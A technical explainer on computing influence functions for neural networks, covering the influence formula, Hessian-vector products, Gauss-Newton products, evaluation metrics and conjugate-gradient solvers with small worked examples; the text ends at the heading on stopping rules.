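# LiSSA and conjugate-gradient solvers for influence functions in neural networks

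## Influence scores and the linear system behind them

Influence functions estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example had been absent or weighted slightly differently. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s on small regression problems, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In one example, they trained a classifier to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after deliberately removing most of the children from the training data. Only four children remained, three of whom had been readmitted, and the classifier got many children in the test set wrong. For one of these errors, the four most influential training records were those of the four children, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient's.

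Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, to find which training text influenced a given answer. Computing the scores requires solving a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as the model has parameters. For a neural network, that system is too large to write out. Koh and Liang used two iterative solvers that avoid writing it out: conjugate gradients (CG), a classical algorithm, and LiSSA, which uses small random batches of training data.

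### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector θ. For each training example zᵢ the loss L(zᵢ, θ) is a number that measures how badly the model does on that example. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

The gradient ∇R is the vector of the p first derivatives of R, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and is zero at a minimum.

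The Hessian, H, is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives, with entry ∂²R/∂θⱼ∂θₖ in row j and column k. It is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. For a direction u of length one, uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss along u, which is positive where the loss bends upward. If H only scales u, so that Hu = au for some number a, then u is an eigenvector and its eigenvalue a is the curvature along it. A symmetric matrix has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so near a minimum the loss looks like a bowl with p axes, steep along some and almost flat along others. According to Grosse's 2021 course notes, *Taylor Approximations*, the Hessian of a network in training usually has some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many that are zero.

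### Deriving the influence formula

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ at which R is smallest. Give example zᵢ a small extra weight ε, and write θ(ε) for the new minimum:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is θ̂. At ε = −1/n the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. (Retraining without the example would divide by n − 1 instead of n, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.)

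The gradient is zero at the new minimum, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0.

Let Δ = θ(ε) − θ̂ be the shift in the parameters and gᵢ = ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) the example's own gradient. Koh and Liang expand both terms to first order around θ̂:

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε gᵢ + ε ∇²L(zᵢ, θ̂) Δ ≈ 0.

The first term vanishes because θ̂ is a minimum. The last is a product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, and drops out. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε gᵢ, or

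Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹gᵢ.

Deleting the example therefore shifts the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹gᵢ. The formula uses the inverse of H because the same change in gradient moves a minimum further where the loss is flatter. Grosse illustrates this with a one-dimensional curve that has two minima. Tilting the curve slightly moves the flatter minimum further than the sharp one.

Usually the interest lies less in the parameters than in some quantity f(θ) that depends on them, such as the loss on one test example. Its gradient at θ̂ is the query gradient, v. By the chain rule,

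change in f on deleting zᵢ ≈ (1/n) vᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

The number vᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is the influence score of example i. When f is a test loss, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the loss, so the example is helpful. The sign convention varies between papers. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) puts a minus sign in front because it measures the effect of adding weight to an example, so a positive score there marks a harmful example.

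The derivation uses three assumptions, and neural networks strain all of them.

The first assumption is that θ̂ is a strict minimum, with every eigenvalue of H positive. Otherwise ∇R(θ̂) may not be zero and H⁻¹ may not exist. Grosse and colleagues give two reasons why this assumption fails in practice. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good minima, which makes H singular. Training also normally stops before it reaches a minimum, which can leave H with negative eigenvalues.

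The second assumption is that the loss is twice differentiable. Networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, do not satisfy this everywhere, and neither does the hinge loss of a support vector machine. Koh and Liang tested the formula on the hinge loss. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, it considerably overestimated the effect of deleting examples. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95 after they replaced the hinge with a slightly rounded version.

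The third is that the reweighting is small. For one example out of many thousands, 1/n is small, so this seems the least worrying. It matters much more for large groups of examples.

### One solve per query

A user typically has one query and wants scores for all n training examples. Read from right to left, vᵀH⁻¹gᵢ calls for a separate linear system for every i. Because H is symmetric, the same number can come from the other side:

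s = H⁻¹v, then score of zᵢ = s · gᵢ.

The vector s is the inverse-Hessian-vector product, or iHVP. It depends on the query and not on the training example, so one solve serves the whole training set, and each score then costs a dot product between two vectors of length p. On the handwritten-digit data that Koh and Liang used, with 55,000 training images, this replaces 55,000 solves by one. Grosse and colleagues count the freedom to work in this order among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining. (Someone with one suspicious training example and many queries would do the reverse, and solve for H⁻¹gᵢ once.)

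Each dot product still requires its gᵢ, so a search for the most influential examples takes a backward pass over the entire training set, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. *LoRIF* (2026) treats these per-example gradients as a bottleneck separate from the curvature for anyone who runs repeated queries over a large dataset. A better solver does not remove this bottleneck.

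### Why nobody builds the Hessian

The textbook way to compute s is to form H and then invert or factorise it. Forming H takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³. Storing it requires memory for p² numbers. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, H has 61 million entries and takes up about 250 megabytes, which a laptop can handle.

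ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that is small by current standards, has 25.5 million parameters (Xie, Girshick and colleagues, 2016, *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*). Its Hessian H has about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up 2.6 petabytes at four bytes each, or 1.3 petabytes if only half of the symmetric matrix were stored. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²² operations. The solution s and the right-hand side v are easy to store because each is the same size as the model, about 100 megabytes. CG and LiSSA never need the full matrix. They use only the product of H with one vector at a time, which automatic differentiation computes without forming H.

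### Condition number, Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

The condition number κ of a positive definite matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It measures how much the curvature varies between directions, and it largely determines how many steps an iterative solver takes. κ can be large even for toy networks. In a small linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, Grosse measured a curvature of about 1.36 along a direction that rescales the weights and 0.00042 along one that rotates them, so κ is at least 3,200.

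The Gauss-Newton matrix, G, is a substitute for H that has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and M the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Hessian of one example's loss is the sum of JᵀMJ and a term containing the network's second derivatives. G drops the second term and averages JᵀMJ over the training set, which is equivalent to replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current parameters. The dropped term is zero if the outputs minimise the loss on every example. G needs only first derivatives of the network, so ReLU units pose no problem, but it is as large as H.

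Damping adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue before inversion, so the system becomes (H + λI)s = v or (G + λI)s = v. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, any positive λ makes G + λI invertible. For H + λI to be positive definite, λ must exceed the magnitude of H's most negative eigenvalue. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues describe damping as a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² on moving away from the trained parameters. Damping also lowers κ, but it changes the solution s.

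### Three yardsticks for a score

Leave-one-out retraining deletes zᵢ, trains again, and measures the change in f that the influence formula is meant to predict. In a neural network, the measured change also includes other effects. Bae and colleagues distinguish a cold start, which retrains from the original initial weights, from a warm start, which continues from the trained ones. Both reach the same minimum when the loss is strongly convex, but in a network they can reach different minima. If the original run stopped early, much of the change after a warm start may come from training for longer.

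The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is their alternative. Let θ̂ now stand for the final parameters, converged or not. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θ̂) + ε L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

Here Dⱼ is a Bregman divergence, the loss on example j at the new outputs minus a linear extrapolation of that loss from the current outputs. It is zero when the outputs don't change and, for a convex loss, never negative, so θ̂ is the exact minimum at ε = 0 even if training stopped before convergence. For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the model's own predictions in place of the labels. The PBRF is in effect the result of fine-tuning the model to change its loss on one example while keeping its other outputs and its parameters near their current values.

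To first order in ε, the PBRF changes the parameters by −ε(G + λI)⁻¹gᵢ, which is the damped influence formula. An estimate built on G can therefore differ from the PBRF only because the first-order approximation is too crude or because the solver got the iHVP wrong. This makes the PBRF the natural benchmark for a solver, though agreement with it doesn't show that the estimate matches the result of actual retraining.

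The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) defined in *TRAK*, tests the scores of many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training set, all the same size, train a model on each, and record f for every model. They then predict f for each subset by adding up the scores of its examples, with the sign set so that a larger sum predicts a larger f. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded values of f, averaged over queries. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a useless one. Wang and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and their experiment with the language model GPT-2 took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

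LDS has become the standard metric, but chance differences between training runs on the same subset affect its values. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show that this noise pulls the score toward zero however many subsets one draws. For a small ResNet on the CIFAR-10 images, the variance between runs was 3.43 times the variance between subsets for the median query. By their formula for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, a flawless method would then score about 0.77 with the usual five runs per subset. For BERT on a language task, the ratio was 0.19 and the same method would score 0.98. The same LDS can therefore reflect different attribution quality on different datasets. The noise is presumably an even bigger problem for leave-one-out retraining, where the signal comes from a single example.

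Summing the scores can also make predictions less accurate. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a nonlinear predictor whose direct forecasts for subsets had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the outcomes, compared with 0.386 when sums of individual scores replaced those forecasts. A sum omits joint effects between examples, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Training on half-size subsets is also a much larger change than the small reweighting that the derivation assumes. A low LDS can therefore have causes that a more accurate solver would not fix.

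### A running example with three parameters

A system small enough to solve by hand shows where the difficulty lies. Take

H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), v = (1, 1, 1).

The matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the three diagonal entries and κ = 10 / 0.1 = 100. The system Hs = v falls apart into 10s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 and 0.1s₃ = 1, with the exact solution

s = (0.1, 1, 10).

Although the query gradient has equal entries along all three directions, the entry of s along the flattest direction is a hundred times its entry along the steepest, and accounts for 99% of the squared length of s.

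This affects the influence scores too. For example, a training example might have gradient g = (5, 0, −0.1), which lies almost entirely along the steep direction. A plain dot product with v, which ignores curvature, gives 4.9. The influence score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which has the opposite sign because s multiplies the small third component by 10. If a solver has found the first two entries of s exactly but has only reached 1 on the third, it gives a score of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which has the wrong sign.

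There is some evidence that flat directions also matter in real networks. In small networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues kept only the part of the iHVP that lay along high-curvature directions and recomputed the scores. LDS dropped substantially, then recovered as they added flatter directions back.

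## Hessian-vector products

Each step of CG and LiSSA requires the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hu for some vector u. Automatic differentiation can calculate it exactly, using about as much computation as a few gradients.

### Pearlmutter's identity

The dot product of the gradient with a fixed vector u is a single number that depends on θ:

φ(θ) = ∇R(θ) · u = Σₖ uₖ ∂R/∂θₖ.

Differentiating it with respect to θⱼ, with u constant, gives

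∂φ/∂θⱼ = Σₖ uₖ ∂²R/∂θⱼ∂θₖ = (Hu)ⱼ.

Hu is the gradient of the scalar ∇R · u. A program can therefore compute Hu without forming the p-by-p matrix H, by computing ∇R, taking its dot product with u and differentiating the result.

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, started from the way the gradient changes over a short step r along u:

∇R(θ + ru) = ∇R(θ) + r Hu + O(r²).

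The Hessian-vector product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along u. Pearlmutter's algorithm computes it by differentiating every line of the backpropagation program along u, using the ordinary sum, product and chain rules. Pearlmutter credits the scalar form to Werbos, who published it in 1988.

A network with one weight in each of two layers, a and b, is small enough to check by hand. With input 1 and target 1, it predicts ab and has the loss L = ½(ab − 1)². Write e = ab − 1 for the error, so that the gradient is (eb, ea). At a = 2, b = 1 the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2). For u = (1, −1),

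φ = eb − ea = (ab − 1)(b − a),

∂φ/∂a = b(b − a) − (ab − 1) = −1 − 1 = −2,

∂φ/∂b = a(b − a) + (ab − 1) = −2 + 1 = −1.

Hence Hu = (−2, −1). Multiplying u by the full matrix, with rows (1, 3) and (3, 4), gives the same answer. Since uᵀHu = −1, even this small network has negative curvature along u.

No known method computes H⁻¹u with as little computation as Hu. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) gives a direct method whose computation grows only linearly with the number of layers, but with the cube of the number of parameters or activations in a layer. This makes it impractical for wide layers, which leaves iterative solvers that use Hu.

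### Exact products by automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation has two modes. Forward mode runs the program once, computing each intermediate value along with its derivative in the direction u, and stores nothing for later. Reverse mode, or backpropagation, runs the program forward, stores the intermediate values, and then works back from the output to compute its derivatives with respect to all inputs at once.

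Reverse-over-reverse follows the scalar form of the identity. It backpropagates to get ∇R, takes the dot product with u, and backpropagates through the whole computation again. The second pass needs the intermediate values of both the loss and gradient computations.

Forward-over-reverse follows Pearlmutter's form and runs forward mode through the gradient program. In the example, a and b start with derivatives 1 and −1. By the product rule, ab has derivative 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1, and so does e. The gradient entry eb has derivative (−1)·1 + 1·(−1) = −2, and ea has (−1)·2 + 1·1 = −1, as before. *The Autodiff Cookbook*, from the documentation of the widely used differentiation library JAX, recommends this order because it saves memory and forward mode has less overhead.

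Estimates of the compute needed for a Hessian-vector product (HVP) differ by a factor of about two. *Rod Flow* (2026) puts forward-over-reverse at roughly twice the compute of one gradient. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts an HVP at about 12 evaluations of the loss, which is four gradients if a gradient takes as much compute as three evaluations, as in JAX's accounting.

In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed the alternatives on an image network, ResNet34, and two transformers, ViT and BERT. In JAX with compilation, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient, and reverse-over-reverse was only slightly slower than the other orders. In PyTorch, a product took four to five times as long as a gradient on the two transformers, and forward-over-reverse was the slower method. Forward-over-reverse used less memory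 in JAX without compilation, as expected, but not with compilation, and it made almost no difference to memory in PyTorch. Overall, they report that a product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and uses two to three times as much memory. The choice of software seems to matter more than the choice between forward-over-reverse and reverse-over-reverse.

Long texts create a separate memory problem. Transformers usually compute attention with FlashAttention, a fused GPU program that never stores the full table of token pairs. But FlashAttention does not support differentiating its backward pass, and the generic fallback stores that table. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *FlashBoB*, found that the fallback ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens for a single attention layer the size of GPT-2 Small's. Their replacement handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU, and on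 complete models it allowed texts two to eight times as long as earlier exact methods did.

### Finite differences of gradients

Subtracting two gradients approximates the Hessian-vector product without a second differentiation. The one-sided version is [∇R(θ + ru) − ∇R(θ)]/r, and the central version is [∇R(θ + ru) − ∇R(θ − ru)]/(2r). In the two-weight example with r = 0.1, the one-sided version gives (−1.99, −1.31) and the central version gives (−1.99, −1.01). The exact product is (−2, −1).

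A smaller r reduces this truncation error but makes rounding worse. As Pearlmutter explains, the computer loses digits of u when it adds the tiny vector ru to θ, and loses more when it subtracts two nearly equal gradients. Martens and Sutskever, in *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, warn that these errors can make the method unusable on highly nonlinear losses. They still recommend finite differences, in 64-bit arithmetic, for testing code that computes exact Hessian-vector products on toy networks.

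Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used central differences for language models of up to 120 billion parameters because the method needs only two ordinary gradient passes, which already work when a model is split across many GPUs. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, one Hessian-vector product over a batch of 80 took 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

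When finite differences with step size r approximate the Hessian-vector product for a vector u of length one, truncation error grows as r² and rounding error as 1/r. At the best r, the expected error is of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. The best r is hard to predict. Theory suggests 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for 32-bit arithmetic, but in tests on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the large eigenvalues stood out clearly only for r between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A solver's vectors can have any length, so it makes sense to rescale u to length one first and then multiply the result by the original length.

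| Method | Time, in gradients | What it keeps in memory | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-over-reverse | 2–3 in compiled JAX, 4–5 for transformers in PyTorch | intermediate values of the loss and of its gradient | ordinary rounding |
| Forward-over-reverse | similar | intermediate values of the loss, with some derivatives along u | ordinary rounding |
| One-sided difference | 1, once ∇R(θ) is known | as for a gradient, plus vectors of length p | proportional to r, plus amplified rounding |
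| Central difference | 2 | as for a gradient, plus vectors of length p | proportional to r², plus amplified rounding |

### The Gauss-Newton product

Solvers that replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, the average of JᵀMJ over the training set, need Gu instead. Martens and Sutskever multiply by the three factors from right to left, for each example:

1. Compute Ju, the derivative of the network's outputs along u, with one forward-mode pass. The result has one entry per output.
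2. Multiply by M, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error (with the usual factor ½) M is the identity, so this step changes nothing. For cross-entropy with softmax probabilities q, M = diag(q) − qqᵀ, and the product with a vector w is q ⊙ w − q(q · w), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Nobody has to build M, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries.
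3. Run an ordinary backward pass, but start it from the vector MJu where backpropagation would normally start from the derivative of the loss. This multiplies by Jᵀ.

In the two-weight example, J = (b, a) = (1, 2) and M = 1, so Ju = −1 and Gu = (−1, −2). The curvature uᵀGu is 1, compared with −1 for H. The difference Hu − Gu is (−1, 1), which is proportional to the error e.

The backward pass here is the usual one, so it doesn't need the second derivative that FlashAttention lacks. But Step 1 needs a forward-mode rule for attention. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes a GPU kernel that computes this derivative tile by tile, reusing the outputs that FlashAttention has saved.

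Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, avoid forward mode altogether. Writing h(θ) for the outputs before the softmax, they approximate step 1 by

Ju ≈ [h(θ + δu) − h(θ − δu)] / (2δ), with δ = 0.01.

The finite-difference estimate of Ju takes two forward passes. A third, at θ, supplies the probabilities for M and the stored values for the backward pass. The method then treats the vector MJu as a constant, takes its dot product with h(θ), and backpropagates through the result. In total, it uses three forward passes and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, this is about 1.7 times the compute of a gradient. The estimate has a truncation error that grows with the length of u because δ stays fixed.

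Storing the network's activations can speed up repeated products. Martens and Sutskever report a 50% speedup for Gauss-Newton products when they compute the activations once and reuse them. This works only while the parameters and data stay the same. CG on a fixed dataset can therefore reuse the activations if they fit in memory, but LiSSA draws new examples at every step and must recompute them.

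### Full dataset or random batch

Both H and G are averages over training examples. If Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i's loss, then

Hu = (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢu.

A Hessian-vector product (HVP) over all n training examples takes on the order of np operations for a model with p parameters, while an HVP for one example takes on the order of p, as Koh and Liang point out. A gradient over the full dataset takes about as much compute as one training epoch. An HVP takes two to four times as much compute as a gradient, so each full-data HVP takes about as much as two to four epochs.

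It takes less compute to draw B examples at random and average Hᵢu over them alone. The result is H_B u, where H_B is the average of Hᵢ over the batch. Every example has the same chance of filling each place in the batch, so the expected value of H_B is H. Multiplication by a fixed u is linear, so the expected value of H_B u is Hu. The batch product is therefore unbiased, which means that it may be far off for any one batch but the errors average to zero over many. If the examples are drawn independently, the variance of the errors falls as 1/B. The same argument holds for G.

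The guarantee requires u to be independent of the batch, which is why LiSSA draws a fresh batch at each step. The guarantee also doesn't extend to inverses. Suppose a one-parameter model has two training examples with curvatures 1 and 3. The inverse of the average curvature is 1/2 = 0.5, but the average of the inverses is (1 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.67. Averaging exact solutions from many small batches would therefore converge to the wrong vector.

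The difference between H_B and H depends on how much the examples vary. Granziol and Juarev found that using thirty times as much data hardly changed the estimated Hessian spectrum of Pythia. This is encouraging for large batches, but their smaller sample still had about 1,000 texts, so the result may not hold for small batches. A stable spectrum also doesn't guarantee an accurate product with a particular u.

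### When second derivatives are missing

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Automatic differentiation software assigns a value at the kink and returns a Hessian-vector product without raising an error. That product is often still informative. If the two-weight network predicted a·max(0, b) instead of ab, its Hessian at b = 1 would be the same as the one computed above, because the curvature comes from the squared error and from multiplying the weights. For negative b, the prediction would stay at zero, so H would be zero too. In either case, the Hessian does not show how close the unit is to switching on or off.

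The hinge loss of a support vector machine is max(0, 1 − s), where s is the label, 1 or −1, times the model's output. It is a harder case because the loss itself is piecewise linear. Koh and Liang trained a linear model with this loss to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, adding a penalty of 0.005‖w‖² on the weights w. If the second derivative at the kink is set to zero, the training examples contribute nothing to H. The penalty alone gives H = 0.01 I, whose inverse multiplies every gradient by 100. This explains why the unsmoothed formula overestimated the effect of deleting examples.

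Their remedy was to keep the trained weights and replace the hinge, for the influence calculation only, with

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks to zero. They then deleted each of the 100 most influential training examples in turn, retrained with the original hinge, and compared the actual change in loss on a misclassified test image with the prediction. The correlation of 0.95 mentioned earlier is for t = 0.001, where the smoothed curve is almost indistinguishable from the hinge. At t = 0.1 it was still 0.91.

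The smoothing works because it restores information about each example's distance from the kink. The second derivative of the smoothed loss peaks at 1/(4t) where s = 1 and fades within a few multiples of t, so examples near the hinge add curvature to the Hessian. The peak is 2.5 at t = 0.1 and 250 at t = 0.001. Smoothing that closely approximates the hinge can therefore create very large eigenvalues, which make the system harder to solve iteratively.

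The test used a linear model with a convex loss, so it supports smoothing in ReLU networks only by analogy. Koh and Liang's convolutional network used tanh units, which are already smooth. For ReLU networks with a smooth loss, the Gauss-Newton product is a more common solution than smoothing.

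## Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradients (CG) computes the iHVP iteratively, using one Hessian-vector product per step. Hestenes and Stiefel published the algorithm in 1952 for linear systems with a symmetric positive definite matrix. In exact arithmetic, it reaches the solution in at most p steps, where p is the number of parameters. Running that many steps is impractical for a large neural network, so CG's usefulness there depends on how close it gets to the solution in the first few dozen or few hundred steps.

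### The linear system as a minimisation problem

The vector s that solves Hs = v also minimises the quadratic function

q(u) = ½uᵀHu − vᵀu,

because the gradient of q is Hu − v, which is zero exactly where Hu = v. If H is positive definite, q is a bowl with a single lowest point. If H has a negative eigenvalue, q has no lowest point, so users of CG add damping or switch to G. The formulas for CG are the same for H, H + λI and G + λI, so H can stand for any of them.

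The height of u above the bottom of the bowl is

q(u) − q(s) = ½(u − s)ᵀH(u − s).

This measure weights the squared error along each axis by the curvature there. In the running example, where H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), an error of 1 in the first entry of u adds 5 to the height, while the same error in the third entry adds 0.05. A solver can therefore reduce q most of the way to its minimum and still have a large error along a direction of low curvature.

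Steepest descent, the simplest method, moves straight downhill to the lowest point along that line, then repeats. In a long, narrow bowl it zigzags, because each step partly undoes the progress of earlier ones. CG chooses its directions so that no step undoes earlier progress.

### The algorithm

CG keeps an estimate u, a search direction d and the residual ρ = v − Hu. The residual is the amount by which Hu still misses v, and it is also the downhill direction of q. The usual start is u = 0, which makes ρ = v, and the first direction is d = v. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

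1. Compute h = Hd, with one Hessian-vector product.
2. Set α = ρᵀρ / dᵀh.
3. Replace u with u + αd.
4. Note the value of ρᵀρ, then replace ρ with ρ − αh.
5. Stop if ρ is small enough or the step limit has been reached.
6. Set β to the new ρᵀρ divided by the old one.
7. Replace d with ρ + βd and return to step 1.

Step 2 finds the distance α that takes u to the lowest point along d. Step 4 updates the residual without a second product with H, because v − H(u + αd) = ρ − αHd. Step 7 forms the next search direction by adding a multiple of the old one to the new downhill direction. Only step 1 uses the model and the data. The other steps are simple arithmetic on the vectors u, ρ, d and h, each of which has one entry per model parameter.

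The correction in step 7 makes the search directions conjugate, which means that dᵢᵀHdⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j. If u moves by αᵢ along dᵢ and by αⱼ along dⱼ, the only term of q that involves both distances is αᵢαⱼdᵢᵀHdⱼ. Conjugacy makes this term zero, so the best distance along one direction doesn't depend on the distance along the other. CG therefore needs to minimize q along each direction only once. Since p conjugate directions span the whole space, CG reaches the minimum of q in at most p steps.

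The formula for β follows from the fact that successive residuals ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, ... are all perpendicular to one another. Step 4 implies Hdₖ = (ρₖ − ρₖ₊₁)/αₖ, and therefore

ρₖ₊₁ᵀHdₖ = −ρₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁/αₖ.

Step 2 implies dₖᵀHdₖ = ρₖᵀρₖ/αₖ. Since ρₖ₊₁ is perpendicular to ρₖ, the residual update gives ρₖ₊₁ᵀHdₖ = −ρₖ₊₁ᵀρₖ₊₁/αₖ. The new direction ρₖ₊₁ + βdₖ is conjugate to dₖ if ρₖ₊₁ᵀHdₖ + βdₖᵀHdₖ = 0, which gives the ratio in step 6. Older directions need no correction because, for j < k, Hdⱼ is a combination of ρⱼ and ρⱼ₊₁, and ρₖ₊₁ is already perpendicular to both. CG can therefore discard every search direction except the latest.

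### Three steps on the running example

With H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and v = (1, 1, 1), the first direction is (1, 1, 1) and the first product is h = (10, 1, 0.1). This gives α = 3/11.1 ≈ 0.27 and a residual of (−1.70, 0.73, 0.97). Then β ≈ 1.46, and the second direction is (−0.24, 2.19, 2.43). Multiplying it by H gives (−2.43, 2.19, 0.24), whose entries sum to zero, so the second direction is conjugate to (1, 1, 1).

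The last column of the table is the influence score of the training example from earlier, with gradient g = (5, 0, −0.1).

| Steps | Estimate u | Length of residual | q(u) | Score u · g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.27, 0.27, 0.27) | 2.09 | −0.41 | 1.32 |
| 2 | (0.09, 1.87, 2.05) | 1.18 | −2.01 | 0.26 |
| 3 | (0.1, 1, 10) | 0 | −5.55 | −0.5 |

The third step reaches the exact solution. Until then the score has the wrong sign, because the third entry of u is still far too small. The residual also gets longer at the first step, even though q falls. CG guarantees that q decreases at every step, but not that the residual gets shorter.

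CG is guaranteed to reach the exact solution in a finite number of steps only in exact arithmetic. Martens and Sutskever warn that CG is unusually sensitive to rounding, and that even on a high-precision machine its estimates can differ significantly from those of exact arithmetic after only 5 to 10 steps. In long runs, CG is best understood as a method of successive approximation.

### The convergence bound

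Let ‖x‖_H = √(xᵀHx), which measures error in the same way as the height of the bowl. Starting from u₀, the estimate after k steps satisfies

‖uₖ − s‖_H ≤ 2 [(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵏ ‖u₀ − s‖_H.

For large κ, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows as √κ. The corresponding bound for steepest descent has κ in place of √κ and no factor of 2. The table shows the number of steps after which each bound guarantees that the error has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value.

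| Condition number κ | CG | Steepest descent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 231 |
| 3,200 | 150 | 7,369 |
| 10,000 | 265 | 23,026 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,650 | about 2.3 million |

The second row uses the lower bound on κ for the small linear autoencoder mentioned earlier, so even a network this small can need a hundred or more steps.

Each step of standard CG uses a product over the full training set of n examples. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues put the total for one influence calculation at about n√κ log(1/ε) single-example products, where ε is the permitted squared error in the H-norm, leaving out constants and the size of the solution. The factor n accounts for most of the computation, while tightening the tolerance adds relatively little because ε appears only inside the logarithm.

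### Why clustered eigenvalues help

The bound uses only the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so it can be pessimistic. In the running example, where κ = 100, it guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error only after 27 steps, but CG removes the error entirely in three.

Starting from u = 0, the estimate after k steps is a combination of v, Hv, H²v and so on up to Hᵏ⁻¹v. CG finds the combination with the lowest q. The residual can then be written as P(H)v, where P is a polynomial of degree k with P(0) = 1. If aⱼ is the jth eigenvalue and cⱼ the component of v along its eigenvector, then

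q(uₖ) − q(s) = Σⱼ ωⱼ P(aⱼ)², with ωⱼ = cⱼ²/(2aⱼ).

CG in effect chooses the polynomial that makes this sum smallest. A polynomial of degree m can be zero at m different points, so if H has only m distinct eigenvalues, CG finishes in m steps however large p is. Toledo and Avron point out in *Combinatorial Preconditioners* that two distinct eigenvalues mean two steps, and that the √κ bound is tight only when the eigenvalues are poorly clustered. With m tight clusters, a polynomial with one root in each cluster can make the error small after about m steps. The clusters have to be tight because a polynomial can be large even near one of its roots. For example, one with roots at 10 and 0.1 has the value −8.9 at 9, so an eigenvalue there would need further steps.

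The same formula shows why CG tends to remove the error along steep directions first. Each root ν multiplies P(a) by (1 − a/ν). In the running example, a root at 10 removes the error along the steepest axis and multiplies the residual along the flattest by only 0.99. A root at 0.1 removes the error along the flattest axis but multiplies the residual along the steepest by −99. After two steps, CG's polynomial has roots at about 9.96 and 0.51. The first is close to the largest eigenvalue, and the second lies between the other two. CG places the roots there even though the flattest direction accounts for 5 of the 5.55 units by which q can fall.

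The spectrum of a neural network usually has some large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, which is fairly favourable for CG. Damping moves the near-zero eigenvalues to roughly λ, where they form a cluster. CG should then need roughly one step for each large eigenvalue outside the cluster, plus a few more because the small eigenvalues that are comparable to λ or somewhat larger spread the cluster out.

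### Stopping rules

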